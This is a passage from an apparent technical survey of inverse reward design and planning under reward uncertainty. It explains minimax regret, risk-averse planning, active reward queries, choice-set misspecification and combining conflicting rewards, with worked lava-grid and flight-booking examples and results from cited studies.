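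The lava is no more dangerous in the second case than in the first, but the agent no longer considers that it might be highly rewarding. Under minimax regret, that possibility matters more than the size of the danger. If the lava could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the largest regret would be 997 for crossing and 1,003 for the detour, so the agent would still cross, as it would for any range centred on zero. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities. If the chance that lava is worth −10 rises to 0.9, crossing is worth −5 on average, but its largest regret is still 7, so the agent still crosses.

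The choice of which rewards to treat as plausible can matter as much as the choice of decision rule. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this choice for rewards inferred from demonstrations. The rewards that fit a demonstration can be arbitrarily large, so every policy's largest regret is infinite unless we limit them. Rewards are often limited to between −1 and 1, but the bias this introduces is unclear.

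Treating all rewards in that range as equally probable favours some behaviours over others. For example, if one door leads to a room with one activity, another leads to a room with two, and we draw the reward for each activity at random from the same range, the second door is the better choice two times out of three. Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that favour no policy over another. They prove that the agent can then plan with the average of the rewards that fit, and they derive a formula for that average. Whether this neutrality is desirable is debatable, since a room with more activities may really be more likely to contain the best one. Similarly, a designer who thinks unfamiliar terrain is more likely to damage a robot than to help it would do better to put that belief into the prior.

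### Why the worst case needs a reference point

The table gives the detour a score of 0 under both rewards. If we measure scores relative to crossing instead, crossing scores 0 under both rewards, and the detour scores −13 if lava is good and 7 if it is bad. The lowest score is then 0 for crossing and −13 for the detour, so a worst-case planner crosses, even though nothing about the lava has changed. The other two rules give the same answer as before, because they depend only on differences between routes under the same reward.

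Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare each path's reward with that of a reference point. They tried three in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*:

- **The initial state.** Its features count as zero, so the agent tends to stay where it is when the rewards elsewhere are very uncertain.
- **The training feature counts.** These are the features the agent would have collected in training by following the proxy, so it tends to look for a path with similar features.
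- **The other paths in the test environment.** The agent subtracts the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all paths, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available under each set of weights.

The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the agent could usually find a path like those available in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

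They also compared two ways of taking the worst case. The agent can find the worst reward for the whole path, or find the worst reward for each step and add up the results. Suppose a path crosses one square of lava and one of ash, and the posterior sample contains two rewards. In one, lava is worth −10 and ash +10, and in the other the values are reversed. The path is worth 0 under either reward, but the step-by-step worst case adds up to −20, a total that neither reward gives.

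The per-step version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust, and this choice made the biggest difference in the comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because they used a limited sample of rewards. The per-step version only needs one reward in the sample to penalise lava and another to penalise ash, whereas the whole-path version needs a single reward that penalises both. They ran this comparison to choose a planner for their main experiments on the same kind of map, so it is weak evidence about which version would work best elsewhere.

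Potential shaping never changes the best policy for a single reward, but it can affect worst-case planning. Shaping only one of the plausible rewards shifts every policy's return under that reward by the same amount, which may make that reward the worst case for all of them. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa et al., 2026) prevents this by requiring the potential to be zero in the starting state. It then replaces each group of rewards that differ only by shaping with a single representative, with a proof that every policy keeps the same worst-case value. The planner therefore doesn't have to search among rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In the paper's experiments, the resulting policies earned higher returns than those from other robust methods and lost less when the reward changed.

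### Minimax regret with uncertain rewards

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one under the same reward, so it needs no separate reference point. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to an agent that knows only a set 𝓡 of plausible rewards. The agent looks for the policy whose largest regret across 𝓡 is smallest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can do better by more than δ under any reward in 𝓡.

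To find this policy, the planner keeps a short list of rewards. It finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over that list, searches 𝓡 for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, and adds that reward to the list. It stops when the search finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. The search takes the most computation. With only a lower and an upper limit for each of 50 reward values, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations of these limits. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

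Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random environments with 10 states and 5 actions each. The agent asked a simulated user whether a particular reward was above some number, and updated its policy after each answer. The minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than the worst-case policies. When the questions targeted the rewards that mattered most to the current decision, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the ranges of the unknown rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width, so the agent could eliminate its regret without knowing most of the reward precisely.

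In a larger problem, the agent allocated computing resources between two servers. Its regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and it had asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. The corresponding worst-case method asked about 68%. However, the simulated user always answered correctly, and the true reward was always in the plausible set. Regan and Boutilier also did not compare minimax regret with posterior-mean planning.

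Randomising can reduce the largest expected regret further. In the first lava example, an agent that crosses with probability 0.65 has an expected regret of 4.55 whichever reward is true, compared with a maximum of 7 if it always crosses. The method in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also spreads behaviour across options, in proportion to the weight of the rewards that favour them. In tests with eight judges, of which six, three or one were correct, it was more robust than ordinary training or pessimistic planning with several reward models. However, randomising does not help when the robot drives into deadly lava.

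In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider policies that cannot randomise, in environments where both the rewards and the transition dynamics may be uncertain. They prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. They focus on an agent that learns which environment it faces just before it starts, but must choose from a few policies prepared in advance. In all their tests, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero. In the lava example, one policy that crosses and one that takes the detour would together remove all regret.

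### Between the average and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer choose how cautious the agent should be. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

The conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst outcomes in the posterior, such as the worst 5%. With λ = 1 the agent does posterior-mean planning, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst outcomes. In the first lava example, crossing has an average return of 3 and a conditional value at risk of −7, so the agent crosses if λ is above 0.7.

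In one experiment, the agent decides when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Leaving them alone usually costs little, but occasionally costs a great deal if the machine is old. The agent never replaces anything when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaces the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of younger ones. Intermediate values greatly improve the worst outcomes and reduce the average return only slightly.

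In another experiment, the agent sees a demonstration that visits only white cells and must decide whether to take a shortcut through red ones. With λ = 0, it takes a short path through one red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and the detour crosses more of them. When Brown and colleagues score the agent relative to the demonstrator, it avoids red cells altogether. The demonstrator's return serves as a reference point, much like the training feature counts in the IRD experiments.

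Both versions outperformed two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that plans for the worst case. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all the methods on the agent's own posterior, so the results do not show how well they would perform if that posterior were wrong. BROIL can solve problems with thousands of states in a few minutes on a laptop if the transition dynamics are known. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

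Another way to move between the two extremes is to replace an uncertain reward r with a single cautious value:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for language models trained on human preferences. β sets the degree of caution. r̃ approaches the average reward as β grows and the worst case as β approaches zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, r̃ is the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. This explains the common practice of subtracting a multiple of the variance.

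That shortcut can be very inaccurate when the rewards do not follow a bell curve. For crossing the lava, the average is 3 and the variance is 100. With β = 2, the full formula gives −5.6, but the shortcut gives −22, even though crossing is never worth less than −7. Hahami and colleagues consider the average adequate when β is large, and the worst case suitable when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. They say that using the worst case can do worse than using the average when the reward models are few or make similar mistakes, because it ignores everything else in the posterior.

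### The cost of caution

The main objection to risk-averse planning is that it also keeps the agent away from good things it has never seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a giant pot of gold. If the designer never considered gold, a worst-case planner would avoid it for the same reason it avoids lava.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured this loss in small grid worlds while an agent was learning the reward from a simulated person. He compared four cautious planners: two used the lowest reward for each step across 10 or 100 samples, and two used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times the variance. The planner that subtracted 1 times the variance best combined low regret with low variance. But while the agent was still unsure of the reward, even this planner took very safe routes that earned much less than posterior-mean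 planning. Its regret fell sharply only when the agent had almost learned the reward, and by then posterior-mean planning was optimal too.

We would expect this when the posterior is reasonable, since planning with the posterior mean then has the lowest expected regret. The simulated person chose answers as the agent assumed, so caution had little chance to help in these tests. Liampas also warns that a large variance penalty could lead an agent to do something harmful because the harm is certain. For example, suppose one action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability and another is always worth −50. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives the first action a score of −100, so the agent chooses the second.

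*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves that caution is necessary in some cases and useless in others. In its model, an agent sees a series of situations and either acts or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting earns similar rewards in similar situations, and it is known to be worthwhile in the most familiar one. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time can have infinite expected regret.

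If every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee that average regret will shrink over time, because acting might earn a reward of 1 every time or cause a disaster, and the agent learns nothing by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in situations that are familiar enough and where the evidence has not shown acting to be harmful. Its average regret goes to zero when the situations come from a fixed distribution, although the guarantee becomes much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. The agent also has to observe the true reward after it acts, which an agent with only a proxy cannot do.

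### When a question is worth its cost

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. An agent that asks about the lava in the first example can cross if it is good and take the detour if it is bad, which averages (13 + 0)/2 = 6.5 points. Without asking, the best it can average is 3. The answer therefore adds 3.5 points on average, and the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. If the lava is worth either 0 or −10, the answer adds only 1.5.

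An answer that cannot change the agent's decision has no value, however uncertain the agent is. For example, the agent should cross whether crossing saves 3 points or 20. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise estimates the value of a question by comparing how well the agent would do with and without the answer, and notes that asking about states the agent cannot avoid is pointless. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) adds a rule for stopping when further questions become too burdensome.

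Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same principle to language models. Their assistant generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a benchmark of household cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% of preferences for users unlike any in its examples. An assistant trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked also did worse than the value-of-information assistant, by about 6 percentage points.

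The assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct it after it acted, because an easy correction often gave it the same information as an answer. This makes sense for a draft answer but not for a robot that may be destroyed before anyone corrects it. The assistant looks only one question ahead, and these tests used language models in place of human users.

When mistakes are irreversible, asking for help may be the only way to get a guarantee. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which cannot safely find out by itself. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it uses the answers in similar states. They prove that both its average regret relative to the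 mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks go to zero over time.

An agent that is unsure of the reward can ask about it whenever a state is unfamiliar. Alternatively, it can ask only when its posterior over rewards implies that the answer would be valuable enough. But if every reward it considers gives lava a weight of zero, it will expect no benefit from asking about lava. Asking in unfamiliar states avoids this problem, but only if the agent's measure of similarity can distinguish lava from dirt.

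## Tests with simulated designers

Most tests of inverse reward design (IRD) replace the designer with a program. The researcher picks a true reward, the program writes proxies or answers questions according to it, and the researcher can then calculate exactly how much true reward the agent loses. This calculation is impossible for a person who can't write down what she wants. But the program usually makes mistakes in just the way the agent's model of the designer predicts, so the model is correct by construction. Some researchers have therefore made the model wrong on purpose.

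### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their agents on grid maps they call Lavaland. A robot moves one cell at a time towards a target, and the true reward favours a short path that avoids grass and lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The baseline was a literal agent, which takes the proxy reward at face value. The other agents use the proxy to infer a posterior over the true reward, then plan for the worst case. The four conditions differed in what the robot could observe.

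| Condition | What the robot observes | Result on the test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The IRD agents entered lava less often than the literal agent |
| Conflicting sensors | Two sensors that agree in training, but on lava one detects grass and the other a target | The IRD agents entered these deceptive cells less often |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no lava indicator | Much the same pattern as with indicators |
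| Classifier features | The same 50 numbers, which a classifier turns into the labels dirt, grass and target for the proxy | All the agents did worse |

The conditions with raw observations and classifier features are more realistic, because a designer who forgets about lava will not build a lava detector. In both conditions, the designer intends rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. With raw observations, she collects 1,000 examples of these terrains and fits a weighted sum of the 50 numbers in each observation to the rewards.

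The robot can avoid lava without an indicator for it because lava produces unusual numbers. Suppose one of the 50 numbers is temperature, and dirt, grass and targets are all equally cool. The weight on temperature then makes no difference to behaviour in training, so the posterior includes rewards that strongly penalise heat. A worst-case planner therefore stays off hot ground.

Classifier features are harder for two reasons. First, the classifier has to give every lava cell one of its three labels, and the literal agent heads for any cell labelled "target". If the classifier labels lava cells "target" 10% of the time, a map with five lava cells has a 41% chance of containing at least one false target. Second, the IRD agents look for a weighted sum of the raw numbers that explains the proxy's behaviour, but the proxy depends on labels, which are not a weighted sum of those numbers. The agents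 therefore have to find a reward that approximates the labelled behaviour and also work out which of its weights are uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava. This differs from regret because a robot that never leaves its starting cell would get a perfect score, and a detour of 40 cells counts the same as a detour of two. The researchers justify the measure by arguing that a conservative robot should avoid terrain it has never seen.

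In the side-effect and conflicting-sensor conditions, the proxy was drawn at random instead of being chosen by a simulated designer. The results show that the inference and the planner together keep a robot away from unfamiliar terrain, but they provide little evidence about whether designers choose proxies the way the likelihood assumes.

### Comparing poor options

The agent can learn from a finished proxy which behaviour the designer considers best in the training environment, but not how she ranks the alternatives. In active inverse reward design, Mindermann and colleagues replace the finished proxy with a series of questions. For each question, the designer picks from a small set of rewards the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, and the agent updates its posterior with the IRD likelihood. This update takes little computation when the set is small, because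 the normalising constant includes only the rewards in the set.

The flight-booking example shows why a choice between two poor rewards can be informative. As before, Alice would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Suppose her training menu contains the three flights below, and the assistant offers her two rewards. Reward A subtracts the price and adds 5 for a stop. Reward B does the same but also subtracts 3 for a night flight.

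| Flight | Reward A | Reward B | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 dollars, non-stop, day | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 6 dollars, one stop, night | −1 | −4 | −14 |
| 8 dollars, one stop, day | −3 | −3 | −13 |

Reward A makes the assistant buy the night flight, while reward B makes it buy the 8-dollar flight. Both purchases are bad because the bonus for stops steers the assistant away from the 7-dollar flight. But Alice prefers the 8-dollar flight, so she picks reward B, which suggests she would pay more than 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. The assistant needs to know this to choose correctly between the 6-dollar night flight and the 8-dollar day flight on the test menu. The assistant could not have learned this from her finished proxy, because the 7-dollar flight is the best one on the training menu no matter how large her night penalty is.

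When a perfectly rational designer chooses a finished proxy from five rewards that lead to different behaviour, there are only five possible outcomes. Comparing the rewards in pairs can reveal her complete ranking, out of 120 possibilities.

The agent chooses its questions by their expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given the true reward, which comes only from noise in the designer's choices.

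Suppose the assistant thinks Alice's night penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 30 dollars. At β = 0.5, she would pick reward B with probability 0.27 if the penalty is 0 and almost certainly if it is 30, so the question about A and B has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. A question about two rewards that both lead to the 7-dollar flight has an expected gain of zero, because her answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss whether or not the assistant knows the penalty.

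Checking every possible set of rewards would take too long, so the agent builds each question by adding one reward at a time. In the tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions.

Mindermann and colleagues used two kinds of environment. One was a menu of 100 flights with 20 features each. The other was a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 objects, where the agent should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. The agent learned in a single training environment, and they measured its regret in 100 new ones with posterior-mean planning. Their comparisons gave these results:

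- With questions chosen at random, small sets led to lower test regret than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, even though IRD could update repeatedly in this comparison.
- On the first question, larger sets did better, because they identify the best training behaviour sooner. Small sets helped only once the agent needed to learn about worse behaviour.
- Choosing questions by information gain reduced test regret well below the levels for random questions and ordinary IRD.

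These comparisons favour the method because the agent correctly assumed that the simulated designer followed the IRD likelihood with β = 0.5, and because the true reward was always one of the candidates. A person might find it difficult to judge between two rewards that lead to bad behaviour in different ways, so Mindermann and colleagues also tried questions in which the designer sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. The designer could do this with sliders while watching how the behaviour changes. Tuning one feature at a time was effective.

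In another test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the designer could still choose only among weighted sums. For example, Alice might mind a night flight only if it also has a stop. An agent that considered rewards with such combinations could learn them from the designer's choices. An agent that wrongly assumed a weighted sum became confident and had high test regret, because more answers narrow its posterior to the weighted sums that fit best, even though none of them is right. The spread of a posterior is therefore not a reliable warning sign, and an agent that asks for help only when its posterior is wide would not have asked in this test.

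Active IRD also cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as night flights when the menu has none. Mindermann and colleagues suggest choosing the environments as well as the questions.

### Choosing the environment

In practice, designers revise a reward when they come across an environment where it fails. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan try to find such environments before the robot is deployed. The robot infers a posterior over the true reward from the designer's proxy for a few environments. It then searches a large collection of development environments for the one where a new proxy would give it the most information about the true reward. The designer looks at the robot's behaviour there and revises her proxy, and the cycle repeats.

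The robot looks for environments in which the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, because it would learn nothing from a new proxy if they all led to the same behaviour. The current proxy often fails in such environments, although the robot does not search for failures directly. With the flight-booking assistant, one such environment would be a menu offering a cheap night flight and a more expensive day flight. Alice would see the assistant buy the night flight and realise what she had left out.

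Calculating the expected information exactly takes too much computation. In the tests, the robot considered 64 environments at a time and represented its posterior with 500 sampled rewards, which still meant solving up to 32,000 planning problems for each proposal. It looked only one revision ahead and, to simplify the calculation, assumed that the designer's next proxy would equal the true reward. Each proposal took four minutes.

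The tests used a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. There were about 274,000 possible development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. The main difference was that the other cars started closer in the deployment environments. He and Dragan measured regret in 500 of the deployment environments and divided it by the difference between the best and worst returns in each to make the figures comparable.

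They compared their method with picking environments at random and with picking the ones that looked most difficult, where cars and cones were nearest. Over nine rounds, planning with the posterior mean led to significantly lower regret when their method picked the environments than when either alternative did (p < 0.05). Planning with the posterior mean also did better than using the latest proxy literally. This was true whether the simulated designer wrote one proxy for all the environments so far or a separate proxy for each new one.

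The environments that the method proposed also exposed more of the reward's faults, with higher regret relative to the average in deployment than for the alternatives. One proposed environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, looked easy, but the robot's car crashed. Environments that merely looked difficult tended to be repetitive, and earlier proxies had often already handled them.

In this test, unlike most such tests, the robot had an incorrect model of the designer. The simulated designer's β was 0.1 divided by the number of environments, but the robot assumed β = 1, so it overestimated her reliability at least tenfold. He and Dragan made her this noisy because her proxies otherwise became nearly perfect once they had to work in several environments. The method's success suggests that it can tolerate some overestimation of β, at least when the designer's mistakes are still random.

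The method needs a simulator and a good collection of environments. It works best when the development environments include everything the robot will encounter in use, and the designer gets no warning about situations missing from them. She can add a feature when she notices one is needed, and the robot then recalculates its posterior from all her earlier proxies. But someone still has to add environments that contain situations such as night flights or lava. He and Dragan also tested the method with robotics experts, whose true rewards nobody could calculate.

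In Liampas's risk-averse batch active IRD, the robot instead stores the environments it encounters during use until it has a batch. It then uses the active IRD approach to select one question for the whole batch, which the designer answers separately for each environment. The answers can differ because a reward that works well in one environment may work badly in another. The posterior from each batch becomes the prior for the next.

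Liampas counted how many answers the agent needed to identify the true reward in small grid worlds:

| Method | Environments per batch | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRD in one environment | – | Near-optimal after about 50, but never identified the true reward |
| Four batches, up to five questions each | 5 | 30 |
| Eleven batches, one question each | 5 | 15 |
| Four batches, up to three questions each | 10 | 10 |

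Asking the same question about ten maps was more informative than asking several questions about five. This fits results on inverse reinforcement learning, where demonstrations from different environments can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations from one environment leave open. Asking fewer questions saves the designer less work than it might seem, since one question about ten maps still requires ten answers. When Liampas had the simulated designer give a single answer for a whole batch, the posterior never converged on one reward.

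In another experiment, each new batch contained features absent from all earlier batches. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, only slightly more than when all the features were present from the start. This partly overcomes the limit of active IRD. But the agent learns about a feature only after encountering it, which would be too late if the feature were deadly lava, so the method also uses cautious planning. While the agent was very unsure of the reward, cautious planning reduced the variance in the possible value of its routes by almost half, but it also led to the lower returns described earlier. As in most of these studies, the simulated designer answered according to the agent's own model.

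### When the agent is wrong about the designer's options

Freedman and colleagues study the effects of choice-set misspecification, in which the agent is wrong about what else a person could have chosen, as with the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Their experiments use demonstrations, but the same formula covers written rewards.

The possible errors fall into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option across the person's list and the robot's list is on the person's list. The number shows how the robot's list differs from hers.

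| Class | Does the person have the best option? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds some she doesn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds some she doesn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a robot whose list only leaves out some of the designer's options cannot include a best option that she lacks. If she chooses an option that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

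Regret can be negative here because Freedman and colleagues define it differently from the standard formula. They compare the robot with another that has the correct list and draws the correct conclusions from the same demonstration:

their regret = true return with the correct list − true return with the wrong list

These figures measure only the harm from having the wrong list, not the total loss. The robot with the correct list may itself be far from optimal, and if both robots lose 5 points compared with the best policy, the figure is zero. The figure can also be negative, when a robot with the wrong list becomes, by luck, more confident in the true reward than the evidence justifies.

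The figures come from 24 tests per class, on four grids with lava and a goal. The median was zero in every class, so the error usually didn't change what the robot did. The means for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one class into the other.

Freedman and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose that any two lists X and Y are as likely to occur one way round as the other, and that the person would make the same choice c from either. Let R(X, c) be the true return of a robot that sees c and believes that her list was X. If her list is X and the robot assumes Y, their regret is

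R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If her list is Y and the robot assumes X, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the negative of the regret when X and Y are swapped. The two cases are equally likely, so they cancel and the expected regret is zero.

The theorem is correct, but its conditions are unlikely to hold for real designers. People overlook options far more often than they have options that a robot with a complete list would miss. The requirement that the designer make the same choice from both lists also excludes the B classes, in which she would have chosen something better if she could.

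Class B3 is by far the most harmful, with a maximum regret of 24.7, against 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3. It can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what a person wants. For example, suppose a person dislikes lava but can demonstrate only a path with 10 squares of lava or one with 12, and she chooses 10. The robot assumes that she could have shown paths with 0, 3 or 10 squares, so she seems to have chosen the most lava available. It considers two rewards, +1 or −1 per square, with equal prior probability. At β = 1, it becomes more than 99.99% sure that she likes lava, whereas the correct list of paths would have made it 88% sure that she dislikes it.

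In class B2, the robot's list includes every option on the person's, so it contains at least one worse option that she turned down, provided she had more than one to choose from. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list too long rather than too short, which makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But if the robot in the example adds the 12-square path to its list, it still assigns a 99.96% probability to her liking lava, because the options with hardly any lava outweigh the one that is slightly worse.

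Their example with a biased person has the same weakness. She considers only demonstrations that end at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its list of possible demonstrations also includes a path that avoids lava and never reaches the goal. That path would have been better, but it does not occur to her, and she demonstrates a long route through lava. The robot infers that she considered the other path and rejected it. The resulting regret is 0.666, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2. This error belongs to class B2 because the robot's list contains all her options plus a better one, so a longer list would not have prevented it.

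Active IRD largely avoids this problem because the agent supplies the options, though its inference can still be wrong if the designer doesn't examine them all. When she writes her own proxy, as in ordinary IRD and assisted reward design, the agent has to assume which other proxies she considered.

A wrong assumption about how the person communicates can be even worse. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a robot that chooses among several levers on behalf of a person who is still learning which one pays best. She can use her own choices purely as signals, such as picking one lever to mean that the last payout was good and another to mean that it was bad. If the robot knows the code, the pair can learn as fast as possible. If it reads her signals differently, there is no limit to how badly they can do. An agent risks a larger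 loss when it relies more heavily on the designer's choices having a particular meaning and they don't have it.

### Combining two rewards that conflict

An agent may discover that one of its models is wrong when two sources of evidence disagree. Suppose Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. An agent that learns from her words infers a reward for toast, while one that learns from her choices infers a reward for cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation.

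Multiplying the likelihoods is a poor way to combine this evidence. Every candidate reward makes either her words or her behaviour very improbable, so the posterior depends on tiny probabilities that the models were not designed to estimate accurately. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose falling back on a broader distribution. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces each possible reward in three steps.

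1. Pick a random proportion b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in the training environment. A proportion b of them come from an agent that optimises one of the conflicting rewards, and the rest from an agent that optimises the other.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards. Each one leads to behaviour whose feature counts are a mixture of those from the two original rewards. If the original rewards lead to true values V₁ and V₂, the value of the new behaviour is

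αV₁ + (1 − α)V₂

for some α between 0 and 1. This can never be lower than the smaller of V₁ and V₂, so following any reward in the distribution is at least as good as following the worse of the two originals. No stronger guarantee is possible for rewards of this kind. It also means that if both originals are terrible, everything in the distribution is terrible too.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD against other methods in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but cannot reverse any of these steps. It pursues reward while trying not to destroy options it may need later. When one reward favours cake and the other toast, the agent should make dough and then stop. If the two rewards were added together, it would follow the larger one. MIRD was among the methods that least often followed only the larger reward, although it occasionally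 did nothing instead of making dough.

MIRD can fail because it assumes the right behaviour lies between the two it starts from. Suppose one reward gives 3 for cake and 1 for pasta, and the other gives 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Neither would lead the agent to make pasta, so MIRD excludes pasta and the agent turns the flour into dough. But the 3 for cake and the 3 for toast could both be mistakes, in which case Alice wants pasta and the flour is gone. To cover this case, a variant called MIRD-IF considers every reward that takes each weight from one original or the other. With it, the agent keeps the flour, but it would also hold off on making dough if Alice really did want cake or toast.

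MIRD's guarantee covers only the environment in which it simulated the trajectories, which creates a further problem for an agent in a new environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a menu of four flights: 1 dollar for 9 hours, 2 dollars for 5 hours, 6 dollars for 2 hours and 9 dollars for 1 hour. An assistant whose reward mostly penalizes price buys the 1-dollar flight, and one whose reward mostly penalizes duration buys the 9-dollar flight. If half of MIRD's simulated purchases follow each reward, they include both extremes and almost never the flights in between. A weighted sum of price and duration can explain this pattern only if both weights are positive, so that the reward increases with price and with duration.

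On the training menu, this strange reward does no worse than the worse of the two original rewards. On a test menu with a 2-dollar flight of 2 hours and a 9-dollar flight of 9 hours, it makes the assistant buy the slow, expensive flight, which both original rewards would reject. MIRD-IF also considers equal penalties for price and time, under which the 2-dollar flight is best on the training menu. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD-IF when including the true reward matters most, but the number of combinations it considers can double with every feature on which the two rewards disagree.

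## Studies of people designing rewards

People make mistakes that no simulated designer is programmed to make. Researchers still need a true reward to calculate the regret these mistakes cause, so most studies give participants a goal instead of asking what they want.

### One reward for each environment

Designers who tune one reward for several environments often find that a change that fixes one breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot multiplies their IRD likelihoods. If ŵᵢ is the proxy for environment Eᵢ, then

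P(w | ŵ₁, …, ŵₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ŵ₁ | w, E₁) × … × P(ŵₙ | w, Eₙ)

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer writes each proxy without regard to the others. In a new environment, the robot uses posterior-mean planning.

Averaging the proxies' weights would be simpler, but it can produce wrong choices because a designer has no reason to set a weight that makes no difference in her current environment. Suppose Alice first sees the menu with a 6-dollar flight with a stop and a 7-dollar non-stop flight, both by day. She writes a penalty of 5 for stops and leaves the night penalty at 0. Her second menu has a 6-dollar night flight and an 8-dollar day flight, both non-stop, so she writes a penalty of 3 for night flights and leaves the stop penalty at 0. The averages are 2.5 for stops and 1.5 for night flights. On the second menu, the assistant then scores the night flight at −7.5 and the day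 flight at −8, so it wrongly buys the night flight, which Alice's original penalties for that menu would have prevented. Multiplying the likelihoods avoids this error because it treats the first proxy as evidence only about stops and the second as evidence only about night flights.

In the first user study, 30 people recruited online designed rewards for a robot crossing a grid with several kinds of terrain, using sliders to set the weights. Everyone worked on the same five maps twice, first designing a separate reward for each map and then one reward for all five. The researchers chose the true reward and showed participants the path it produces on each map. Participants had to find weights that reproduced those paths. The researchers then calculated regret on 100 new, randomly generated maps.

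The second study had 60 participants and used a robot arm that moved around a table, a vase and a person. Four sliders controlled the importance of the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time than joint design, led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and raised ease-of-use ratings by 84.6%. In the grid study, the ratings more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so they must have risen less in the robot arm study.

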